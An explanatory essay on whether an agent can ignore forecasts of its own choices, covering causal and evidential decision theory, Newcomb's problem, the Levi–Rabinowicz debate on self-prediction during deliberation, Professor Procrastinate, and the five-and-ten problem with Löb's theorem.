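# Can an agent ignore predictions of its own behaviour? Self-prediction in updateless decision theory

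## What does it mean to ignore a forecast of one's own choice?

A self-forecast is a belief or statement about what an agent will choose, available to the agent before it chooses. People often make such forecasts about themselves, and their friends and doctors make them too. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Philosophers who work on it disagree about what an agent should do with a self-forecast, and about whether the agent can ignore it.

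Suppose a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill lie on a table, you may keep one of them, and you care only about the money. A forecaster who was right about 99 of the last 100 people tells you that you will take the five. Her forecast doesn't change the value of either bill, so the ten still looks better by five dollars. But if she is right again, you are about to make a silly mistake. Most people would say that you should ignore her and take the ten. That is sensible advice, but "ignore her" could mean that you refuse to believe her, that you believe her and reach for the ten anyway, or that you made up your mind before she spoke.

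### Acts, states and credences

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options. The states are the ways the world might be, defined so that exactly one is true. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence in the corresponding state.

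The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who concludes that she shouldn't study because she will have more fun if she doesn't, whether she passes her exam or fails. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely either way. She should weight each outcome by P(S|A), her credence in state S on the supposition that she does A, which equals P(S & A) divided by P(A) whenever P(A) is above zero. In the book's example, she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing without fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5 and failing with fun −2. Studying then has the higher expected utility, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, compared with 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

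Studying helps cause a pass, but one event can also be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is some evidence that the second will too, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Some acts are likewise evidence of states they don't influence, and decision theorists disagree about how to weigh the states in such cases.

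Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

Here u(A, K) is the utility of doing A when K is true, and the sum runs over every K. Each state K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete description of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. She has no control over which K is true, so the weight P(K) is the same whichever act she is evaluating.

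Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(K|A) u(A, K)

Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives definitions under which CDT and EDT can sum over the same dependency hypotheses K and the same utilities. The only difference is that CDT weights the utilities by P(K) and EDT by P(K|A). This difference has no effect in the case of the two bills, because only one dependency hypothesis is in play (take the ten and get ten, take the five and get five). Both formulas therefore give 10 for the ten and 5 for the five, whatever the forecaster announced. For EDT, the agent must not be completely certain which bill she will take, since P(K|A) is undefined when P(A) is zero.

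### Newcomb's problem

The two theories come apart in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars. An opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago a predictor made a forecast of her choice. If the forecast was one-boxing, the predictor put the million in the opaque box; if it was two-boxing, the predictor left the box empty. The agent knows all of this. She also knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. In dollars:

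| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The columns are the two dependency hypotheses. Let utility equal money. For EDT, the credence that the million is there is 0.99 on the supposition of one-boxing and 0.01 on the supposition of two-boxing, so

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

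One-boxing wins by a wide margin. The predictor doesn't even have to be very good: with these payoffs, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

For CDT, nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the box, so both acts get the same credence, p, that the million is there:

U(one-box) = 1,000,000p

U(two-box) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing yields a thousand dollars more than one-boxing at every value of p. The agent's prediction of her own choice may well affect p. She should put p at 0.01 if she is sure that she will two-box, and at 0.99 if she is sure that she will one-box. But in Newcomb's problem, at least, changing p changes both totals by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

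After half a century, philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for two-boxing in which a friend can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so the agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would tell her. One-boxers reply that they nearly always get a million. Two-boxers answer that people who fly business class are richer than people in economy, but buying the ticket doesn't make them rich. The philosopher David Lewis, a defender of CDT, dismissed the evidential approach as "managing the news".

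In this story, a worse act accompanies a good state that it does not cause. That structure is less artificial than the story itself, and two prisoners who think alike are in much the same position. Suppose each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. Each is better off confessing, whatever the other does. But if one is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does, the evidential sum is −4 for confessing and −2.4 for silence.

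According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of CDT accept that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, but still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes to choose. Updateless theories evaluate the choice from the earlier standpoint. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe, and the prior is the set of probabilities the agent starts with, before making those observations. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent follows the policy that is best by the prior, even after observations that would change the ranking of acts.

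### Where a self-forecast comes from

In the standard Newcomb problem, the prediction has already determined what is in the box, but the predictor doesn't tell the agent what it predicted, so the prediction is not yet a self-forecast. She could get a self-forecast in several ways, and the way she gets it matters.

The most familiar basis for such a forecast is the agent's own record. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White (2020) imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money and announces that he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only predicting what anyone who knows him would predict. White finds something evasive in this, because the friend treats his own conduct as a thing to speculate about when it is his to decide. But White does not conclude that people should never predict their own behaviour. Suppose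 it would be nice to call your mother on Mother's Day, provided that you are kind to her, but your calls usually end with you saying something cruel. That record looks like a good reason not to call.

The prediction that you will be cruel on the phone concerns a later choice, and it bears on your present choice much as a weather report would. The gambler's prediction, however, is about the choice he ought to be making now. Predictions like his cause the trouble, and the case of the bills on the table is an example.

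An agent may also work out its choice from knowledge of how it is built. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss agents that are part of the world they reason about, such as a program with access to its own source code. Standard Bayesian theory assumes a reasoner who gives probability 1 to every logical truth. What a given program does with a given input is a logical truth, so an ideal reasoner who knows its own code should already know its own action. Unlike a record of making the same choice in 99 cases out of 100, a valid proof leaves no room for an exception. People have a milder version of this knowledge. When offered the ten or the five, you know from what you want, rather than from your past choices, that you will take the ten.

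Finally, somebody may tell the agent the forecast. Unlike the other two sources, an announcer can decide what to reveal, and the agent may react to hearing it. The post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy, and a contrary man named Bob. Bob refuses to do an act if the prediction he sees gives it a probability of at least 50%, and does it if the probability is lower. The machine's 99% accuracy holds for Bob when he hasn't seen the prediction, but it is very weak evidence of how accurate the machine will be once he has. Similarly, if the forecaster at the table sealed her 100 earlier forecasts in envelopes, her record is good evidence about people who haven't heard what she expects of them, but you have heard what she expects of you.

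### Four meanings of "ignore"

An agent who ignores a self-forecast may be doing any of these things:

1. She forms no belief about what she will choose.
2. She holds the belief but does not use it as a reason for or against any option.
3. She acts the same whatever the forecast says.
4. She ranks her options from a state of information that lacks the forecast.

People disagree about whether anyone can be in the position item 1 describes, or must be in it while deliberating. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", but others think a person can put odds on her own decision while she is making it.

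It is easier to picture an agent who has a belief about what she will do but doesn't use it to decide. White considers someone lying in bed who thinks it more likely than not that she will stay there. This belief doesn't work as a reason to get up, because if it persuaded her, she would then expect to get up and would no longer hold it. Nor is it a reason to stay in bed, because she regards the choice as hers and so thinks she can make the prediction false. She can keep the belief, but it doesn't help her decide. White cites Wolfgang Spohn's description of this attitude, in which the decision maker picks the act he likes most, "be its probability as it may". The formulas for CDT and EDT fit this attitude, since neither has a separate term for P(A), the agent's credence that she will do A.

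*Does deliberation limit prediction?* points out an exception: Bob might enjoy proving predictors wrong, in which case it seems no fallacy for him to take a prediction into account. Such enjoyment also shows how the second and third meanings differ. Suppose a woman at the table gets one dollar's worth of pleasure from defying a forecast. If the forecaster says "five", she values the ten at $11 and the five at $5. If the forecaster says "ten", she values the ten at $10 and the five at $6. She takes the ten both times. The forecast is among her reasons each time but makes no difference to what she does.

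Conversely, your act can depend on a forecast even when the likelihood of your acting that way is no part of your reason. Suppose a friend who has eaten at the restaurant and knows your taste predicts that you will order the fish. You order it because the fish must be good if she expects you to want it, and you would have ordered the lamb had she said lamb. Bob can even decline to form any view about what he is going to do and still let each prediction influence what he does, because he only needs to know what the machine displayed. Demski and Garrabrant speak of an agent's pattern of responses to the things a predictor might tell it. This response pattern is the part of a policy that specifies what the agent does for each forecast it might hear. An agent ignores forecasts in the third sense if its pattern is flat, meaning that it does the same thing whatever the forecast, whereas Bob's pattern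 is as far from flat as it could be.

Updateless theories require an agent to rank its options from a state of information that lacks the forecast. The agent can do this while fully believing the forecast, just as a judge may be convinced by inadmissible evidence and must still decide the case without it. This sort of ignoring removes more than the second sort does. At the restaurant, you gave no weight to the bare likelihood of your ordering fish, but you kept what the prediction taught you about the kitchen. If you rank the dishes as you would have before your friend spoke, you also set aside what you learned about the kitchen, and you may end up with the lamb.

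If you rank policies from the same earlier standpoint, the forecast can affect your choice again. Before your friend speaks, you know that her predictions follow the quality of the food, so the rule "order whatever she predicts" can rank highest. You then follow the rule and eat the fish because she predicted it, even though you ranked the policies without knowing her prediction.

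## Can someone who is still deciding hold a probability for what she will do?

If someone who is still deciding cannot have any belief about what she will choose, she has no prediction of her own to ignore. Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction suggests that no one can hold such a belief while deliberating, and Spohn argued for much the same view in 1977.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz separates a weak and a strong version of the slogan. On the weak thesis, an agent who is choosing does not give any of her options a credence of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, she gives them no credence at all. A woman choosing between the two bills on the table who thinks it 99% likely that she will take the ten violates only the strong thesis.

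If the strong thesis is true, she must also do without credences about anything for which her act is evidence. Take Newcomb's problem, with its 99% accurate predictor. Let q be the agent's credence that she will one-box and p her credence that the million is in the box. The probability calculus requires that

p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), and so q = (p − 0.01) / 0.98

An agent who thinks it 50% likely that the box is full therefore has a credence of 50% that she will one-box, even if she has never considered it. If she cannot have a credence about whether she will one-box, she cannot have one about whether the box is full either.

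This looks like a problem for CDT, which relies on credences like p, though it doesn't affect a two-boxer's answer here, which is the same whatever p is. It is less of a problem for EDT. Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have credences conditional on an act without having a credence for the act itself, provided that she doesn't define the conditional credences in terms of the unconditional one. For example, you can be 90% confident that you will pass if you study, while having no view on whether you will study.

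### Betting on your own act

The main argument for the strong thesis starts from an account of what a credence is. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who founded the modern theory of partial belief in 1926, held that the degree of a belief is roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it, and that bets are a sound way to measure it. Suppose a ticket pays $18 if it rains tomorrow, and you would pay at most $12 for it. Your betting rate is 12/18, or two thirds, which on this account is also your credence in rain. The rate should be the same for other small sums, so you should be willing to pay up to $4 for a ticket that pays $6 if it rains.

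Now suppose that the ticket pays if you take the five-dollar bill, and that you have yet to choose a bill. Your totals are:

| | Ticket costs $12, pays $18 | Ticket costs $4, pays $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket, take the five | 5 + 6 = 11 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Buy the ticket, take the ten | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| No ticket, take the five | 5 | 5 |
| No ticket, take the ten | 10 | 10 |

The odds are the same in both columns, but you do best to buy the more expensive ticket and take the five, whereas if you're offered the cheaper one, you do best to decline it and take the ten. Buying is worthwhile only if the ticket's net gain is more than the five dollars you lose by taking the five instead of the ten. An observer therefore can't infer from your willingness to buy how likely you thought you were to take the five. As Liu and Price (2019) put it in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and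 Prediction*, a bet on your own act just adds a new reward to the act. If credences are betting rates, you have no credence that you will take the five, because you have no betting rate for it.

Rabinowicz, who reconstructs this argument from a short passage in Spohn, finds a gap in it. Buying the $12 ticket is sensible only if the agent is confident that she will then take the five, since otherwise she may end up two dollars down. She will be confident of that if she is certain of her own rationality. But then she would also have been certain, before hearing about the tickets, that she was going to take the ten, which the weak thesis rules out. This defence of the strong thesis would therefore require denying the weak one, which would be odd.

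He then repairs the argument. Suppose you think it merely probable that you would follow through. Offering you the ticket then makes you more likely to take the five, so the offer changes the probability it is meant to measure, as a hot thermometer warms the water. But the repaired argument proves too much. A ticket on whether you will go swimming next Friday also gives you a reason to swim, and few people would conclude that you can have no credence about next Friday. One could avoid this problem by imagining that you forget the ticket as soon as you have bought it, but if you are making the choice right now, you have no time to forget.

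In the end Rabinowicz accepts that you have no betting rate for the act you are choosing, but he gives up the premise that a credence has to be a betting rate. Betting is one way people show their beliefs, and it stops working when the bet interferes with what the belief is about.

He also describes an arrangement that would not interfere with your choice. You sign a contract to trade a ticket at a stated price, and the other party will decide whether you buy or sell it. You have no idea which they will choose, so signing gives you no new motive to take either bill. Suppose the ticket pays $10 if you take the five, and your credence that you will take it is 30%. At a price of $4 you expect to lose a dollar if you have to buy, and at $2 you expect to lose a dollar if you have to sell. You expect no loss either way only at $3. If you judge a contract by the worse of its two expected values,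 you will sign only at $3, and an observer can infer your credence from that price. Rabinowicz admits that such total ignorance is rare, and that you would refuse to sign under some other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's. But the example makes it plausible that you could have a credence even when ordinary bets can't measure it.

In Levi's own betting argument, the woman at the table is offered a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the ten, which she prefers anyway. She can buy the ticket and take the ten as a package, which leaves her with at least ten dollars if the ticket costs no more than a dollar. So she should be willing to pay the full dollar, which makes her betting rate 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will take the ten. By the weak thesis, taking the five is then no longer one of her options. The same reasoning removes every inferior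 option from every choice, so principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi finds that intolerable, so he denies that she has credences about what she will do while she is still deciding.

Rabinowicz replies that you may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry is happy to swerve and accelerate, but he had better not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Likewise, if the woman has any doubt that she will take the ten, she would be foolish to pay a dollar for a ticket that can never pay out more than a dollar.

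In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi answers that such doubts have no place in the example. The ticket doubles the number of options, and someone who chooses "ticket and ten" gets both. An agent who considers the ticket by itself must be treating the choice of bill as outside her control, and then she isn't deliberating about it. This is a fair answer about the package. But Levi also says that the price a deliberating agent would pay does not reveal a degree of belief, which is close to what Rabinowicz had said. They still disagree about whether a credence that cannot set a betting rate is worth having.

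### A belief with no work to do

Levi also complains that Rabinowicz has misdescribed his view. He thinks the weak thesis, as Rabinowicz words it, is trivially false, because a deliberating agent is certain that she will choose exactly one of her options. He also distinguishes a probability of 0 from impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability is 0 that the share of heads will fail to settle at one half, but it is logically possible. So Levi's own weak thesis is that the agent must still regard each option as a serious possibility, whatever its probability.

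Levi's other correction matters more. Rabinowicz had taken him to be arguing that a deliberator who has credences for her options is incoherent. Levi says that she can be perfectly coherent, but that these credences are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". He argues only that she should have no credences for her options if her credences are to determine her betting rates and feed into her expected utilities, and if principles of choice are to have something to rule out.

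So the argument depends heavily on the claim that a probability for one's own act is useless in deciding. Spohn's reason for the claim is that the decision maker simply picks the act he likes most, and he told Rabinowicz that this makes the strong thesis so intuitively plausible. Joyce, in a 2002 paper on Levi, agrees that the probability is no reason to act. As Liu and Price report, he considers "I am likely to do this, so I should" always a fallacy, and doesn't use an act's probability to calculate its expected utility. But he thinks that a belief can be necessary for choosing without being a reason for the choice. A woman who regards the ten as hers to take believes that if she decides to take it, she will. Joyce holds that she can't believe this without having credences about her decision and her act. Liu and Price reply that, as Ramsey thought, someone can hold a conditional belief without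 having credences about its parts.

Joyce's second reason has more to do with what deciding is. On his account, the woman's confidence in "I decide to take the ten" rises as she comes to see that the ten is the better bill, and she has decided once she is certain of it. Her confidence can properly rise this way because beliefs about one's own decision are self-fulfilling, so adopting one supplies the evidence for it. On most other subjects this would be wishful thinking, like growing more confident of sunshine because she wants a picnic. Joyce concludes in a later paper that a free agent who is still deliberating can "legitimately ignore any evidence she might possess about what she is likely to do". He limits this permission to the choice she is making now.

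Rabinowicz has simpler answers to the charge of uselessness. Suppose that yesterday you had good grounds for thinking that you would probably order red wine tonight. You still have those grounds when you open the wine list. Even if the credence has no further use, it does no harm, so you have no reason to lose it. It may also save you some trouble, since you can skip the dessert wines if you never order one and don't much want one now. He adds that credences which change during deliberation seem to explain why some decisions are unstable. Spohn objected that these last two points concern the process of deliberating, which decision theory was never meant to describe. He may be right, but then the charge of uselessness holds only for theories that don't describe that process. An agent may still have a credence that the formula for expected utility leaves out.

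### Hájek's gaps and Miss Marple

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), asks what is supposed to happen to the credence when deliberation begins. Suppose that at noon your credence that you will choose the red wine this evening is one half. At seven you begin to deliberate and the credence disappears, and when you order, a new one appears. Bayesians hold that a rational person changes her credences by conditionalising, which means adopting the credences she already had on the supposition of what she has just learned. But you learned nothing at seven that bears on your choice. Liu and Price (2019) quote Hájek's objections at length in *Heart of DARCness* in order to answer them.

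Hájek also imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, where his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will worry. In another of his cases, you study a file on an unnamed person's decision, estimate how likely each choice is, and then discover that the person is you. It would be odd if all your estimates vanished at that moment, especially as you usually know more about your own mind than other people do.

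Liu and Price begin by arguing that gaps of this kind are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but she found new evidence at lunch and is still thinking it through. It would be wrong to report that she is 75% confident now, and nobody can give a better number until she finishes. Any reasoner who takes time to update her beliefs will have such gaps, so they can hardly be a disaster for probability theory. The analogy with choice is imperfect, because Marple has new evidence to consider, whereas you have none when you choose from the wine list.

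Liu and Price therefore add an argument from what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine yourself. In a 2001 book, the philosopher Richard Moran argued that the same holds for action. When you ask yourself "What am I going to do now?", you normally answer by considering the reasons for doing one thing or another. Liu and Price imagine a guest house whose owner asks at breakfast whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. These are separate questions, and you can answer the second from your habits. If she instead makes the second question whether you expect to order toast today, she has in effect asked the same thing twice.

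On this view, a person who is deciding learns what she will do by deciding it, rather than from the evidence an onlooker would use. That would explain why you lose your estimates when you discover that the file is about you. It also explains the fallacy Joyce noticed. While you deliberate, your view of what you will do depends on your reasons, so it cannot be one of those reasons.

Liu and Price allow that there can still be a number. An app on your phone might use your past breakfasts to put the chance of toast at 80%, and you might remember a credence you had earlier. They just wouldn't call either of these your credence while you deliberate, because you, unlike the app, are responsible for the choice. In their paper on Ramsey and Joyce, they argue that the disagreement between Levi and Joyce is largely about words. Levi keeps intentions separate from beliefs, whereas Joyce counts an intention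 as partly a belief about what one will do, and both deny that earlier evidence constrains it. Their views are certainly close, since Joyce defends these credences but calls them "a kind of epiphenomena", which is almost exactly what Levi says in dismissing them.

This diagnosis is less convincing for someone who keeps believing an outside forecast while she makes up her mind. The philosopher Howard Sobel remarked to Rabinowicz that when we deliberate about what to do, we aren't wondering what we will do. But if someone interrupted us to ask, we would find that we already had an opinion, and it would be strange to say that the question had created it.

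### Predicting and deciding

In a draft paper, *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes deciding from predicting in a way that lets someone who decides still have a belief about what she will do. You expect to lose a tennis match whether you predict that you will lose or decide to throw it, but you reach that expectation by answering different questions. When you predict, you ask whether you will lose and look for evidence, such as your opponent's serve, whereas when you decide, you ask whether to lose and look for reasons to do so, such as a bribe.

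No amount of evidence about whether you will do something settles whether to do it. Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you, truthfully, that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but to walk intentionally you still have to decide to walk, and you will decide for reasons like the sunshine.

Hieronymi thinks many philosophers are mistaken to infer that an agent must put her predictions aside, or move to a different "standpoint", to decide. Suppose your best friend is certain that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement so completely that you are certain too. You still haven't decided, because it is a momentous step and you don't yet see the reasons the way she predicts you will. As you think it over and the reasons become clear, you don't need to suspend your belief in her prediction. If anything, you become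 surer that she knows you well.

In the example, the adoption depends on your decision, and you are certain of it because you are certain how you will decide. An outcome can also be uncertain without depending on your decision, as when a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal and nobody can control it. Deliberation makes sense when the outcome depends on what you decide, even if you are already certain what the outcome will be.

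If Hieronymi is right, even the weak thesis is false. Levi could answer that someone who is certain she will adopt has no other option, and so has nothing to deliberate about. This assumes that an act is an option only if the agent thinks she might do it. Rabinowicz calls that assumption controversial, and it seems too strong in easy cases, where you know that you will take the ten but could still take the five.

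The arguments for crowding out therefore show less than the slogan suggests. Both sides can accept that you have no ordinary betting rate for an act you are still choosing, and that being likely to do something is normally no reason to do it. These points imply that you have no credence only if credences are betting rates, or if a belief must give you reasons for the present choice to count as a belief. Neither condition is compelling, and a deliberator whose reliable friend has told her the odds is a fairly clear example of someone who holds a probability for what she will do.

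### When the record is bad

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Katia Vavova objects that Hájek's examples are too easy, since nobody worries about whether she can carry out a decision to order red wine. Following a case of Berislav Marušić's, she imagines that she is considering running a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will follow through would go against her evidence, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

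She compares this with a marathon that admits runners by lottery, in which she has a 30% chance of a place. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on her running in both cases. But she would be wrong to think about them in the same way, because sticking to her training is up to her and winning the lottery is not. Treating the training as a matter of luck might even cause her to fail.

Vavova doesn't conclude that the runner should ignore the 30%. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may stop abruptly in a stressful month with nobody to help, which makes failure more likely. Vavova says that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. She sketches two ways this might work, without claiming to have worked out either. Perhaps the runner can reasonably be less confident that she will fail than the known chance of failure would suggest, which breaks the usual rule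 that credences should match known chances. Or perhaps a poor record is weaker evidence about a free choice than the odds are about a lottery, so she should hold her estimate less firmly. The second seems easier to accept, since a record of past resolutions is weaker evidence about a runner with a new training partner than a lottery's published odds are about an entrant.

However, marathon training consists of months of later choices, and Spohn's and Levi's arguments don't apply to those. White stresses that the arguments concern only the conclusion of your current deliberation. Levi himself held that a person can predict her own later choices in the same way as she predicts other people's.

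The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites him to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, but he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. That is worse than declining, which would let someone else review the book. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting and not writing is worth 0. If he instead thinks there is a 20% chance that he would write the review, accepting has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he should decline. He should accept only if he is more than 50% confident that he would write it.

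Jackson and Pargetter thought that Procrastinate ought to decline. Their opponents, the possibilists, say that he ought to accept, because he can accept and then write. To them his forecast sounds like an excuse. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Marušić calls it "epistemic evasion" when someone uses evidence to settle a question that is hers to settle by deciding. White replies that a prediction like Procrastinate's need not be evasive. A person may see that she will probably abandon any resolution she makes today, and that she therefore cannot settle the matter now. She can admit this and still accept that she would be to blame for abandoning the resolution.

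It can be right to try something even when one expects to fail. White describes a man, Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He expects that if he goes in to confess, he will walk out again without saying a word. Going in may still be right, because confessing matters so much.

But White also thinks that expected value calculations permit too much. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let this one out some day, so he reasons that he may as well tell it tonight, when it will amuse the popular crowd. If his forecast is right, telling it tonight is better than telling it later for nothing. White objects that the amusement was never a good enough reason to betray a friend, and that Pierre's expectation of betraying her anyway doesn't make it one. In general, White holds that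 a person may settle for second best because of a predicted failing only if her reasons for doing so don't conflict with doing what would be best. Pierre would pass this test if he told the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out when it could do his friend far more harm.

Hieronymi sees nothing wrong with forecasting one's own behaviour as such. A whistle-blower may decide to testify partly because she is certain that she will hold firm under questioning, and nobody would accuse her of bad faith. Procrastinate's trouble is that he predicts he will do one thing but wants himself to do another. Ideally he would make the good outcome likely, for example by making a side bet that he will finish on time. If he can't, Hieronymi thinks it would be irresponsible of him to accept anyway and just redouble his resolve. Even when it is wise to plan around a bad decision one expects to make,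 she sees something wrong with doing so, because the planner is treating her later self as someone she can't count on.

### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if she works out what she would do at each later point and then makes the best choice she can now, given those later acts. A resolute agent picks the plan that is best as a whole and carries it out, even if she would rather do something else when the time comes. Ulysses was sophisticated when he had his crew tie him to the mast, because he expected to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them sing. A resolute Ulysses would have planned to sail past them and kept to that plan without being tied up.

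Sophisticated choice depends on self-forecasts, and Rabinowicz illustrates this with a small game. Player X can stop at once, in which case each player gets 9, or pass the move to player Y. If Y stops, both get 0. If Y passes the move back, X chooses between 0 each and 10 each. X has to predict this trivial-looking last choice before he makes his first move, and Y has to predict it before he makes his. Even if X is sure that Y will pass the move back, he should go on only if he is more than 90% confident that he will pick the 10 at the end, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent who could form no view of his own later choices could not reason backwards through the game.

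The resolute agent lists complete plans and treats each one as a single option. For Procrastinate these are "accept and write", "accept and put it off" and "decline", and "accept and write" is clearly the best. Levi argues that setting out a decision this way is not equivalent to setting it out step by step, which he considers an important consequence of his thesis. When the invitation arrives, Procrastinate's options are to accept or to decline. In January he can predict whether he will write the review in March, but he cannot yet choose whether to.

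A defender of resolute choice can answer that some people do choose in January what they will do in March, and do better as a result. In the example, someone whose resolutions hold gets 10 from the invitation, while a sophisticated procrastinator gets 5. The resolute person doesn't have to disregard any evidence to get the 10. If she has delivered nine of her last ten reviews, her forecast for the next one is about 90%, and a sophisticated chooser with the same record would also accept, since 0.9 × 10 is more than 5. Resolute and sophisticated choice differ on what Procrastinate should do only because his record is so poor. If he accepts, as resolute choice recommends, but turns out not to be resolute, there will be no review.

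## What goes wrong when an agent can deduce its own action?

A program that has deduced its action from its own code gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0, whereas a reviewer with a good record may still doubt that she will deliver her next review. The program's certainty is a problem if it also has to work out what the other actions would lead to.

### Dividing by zero

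Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the five-dollar bill. To evaluate the ten, EDT needs the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent takes the ten:

P(outcome | ten) = P(outcome & ten) / P(ten)

P(ten) is 0, so the probability of taking the ten and getting any particular outcome is also 0. The conditional probability of each outcome given the ten is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. The agent has no figure for the ten, which is different from judging it the worse bill, so nothing in its calculation shows that it is about to make a mistake.

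CDT doesn't divide by the probability of an act, but its formula starts from a list of dependency hypotheses, which specify what each act would lead to. A person looking at two bills can easily write that list. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that this is harder for a machine whose description of the world includes the machine itself. One standard version of CDT represents the situation as a diagram of causes and effects in which the agent's act is a single node. To find out what an act would lead to, you cut that node off from its causes and set it by hand. A complete description of the machine contains transistors but no such node, and CDT doesn't explain how to find one.

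### How a program proves that the ten is worthless

An agent could try to deduce what each act leads to by logic alone. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple agent of this kind, which faces the choice between the two bills. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. One program, U, stands for the universe and pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
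```

The other program, A, is the agent:

```
A():
    search for a proof of any sentence of the form
        [A() = 5 → U() = x] and [A() = 10 → U() = y]
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

Each program can refer to its own code and to the other's. The arrow is the logician's "if ... then", which is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. So if the agent takes the five, every sentence that begins "if the agent takes the ten" is true.

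If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though the design looks sensible. A proof with x > y seems to show that the five pays more than the ten, so an agent that finds one should take the five. Since the ten actually pays more, you would expect the search to find no such proof and the agent to take the ten.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. Suppose such a system can prove that if there is a proof of P, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove P itself. With □X for "X is provable", this is

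□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for the sentences P that it can already prove. A consistent system therefore cannot prove, for every sentence, that its being provable makes it true.

Now let P be the sentence "[A() = 5 → U() = 5] and [A() = 10 → U() = 0]". The system can reason about the two programs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent's search will find a proof with x > y.
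3. The agent therefore returns 5.
4. The universe then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true too, because its "if" part is false.
6. So if P has a proof, P is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.

The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The system can also prove "if A() = 10, then U() = 10", which gives the real payoff for taking the ten. This doesn't contradict P, because the two sentences together imply only that the agent won't take the ten, which is true.

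Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More generally, a spurious counterfactual is a false or empty claim that "if I did B, the result would be bad", which the agent derives from the fact that it will not do B. In this example, the proof is self-fulfilling. It leads the agent to take the five, and that choice is the only reason the proved sentence is true.

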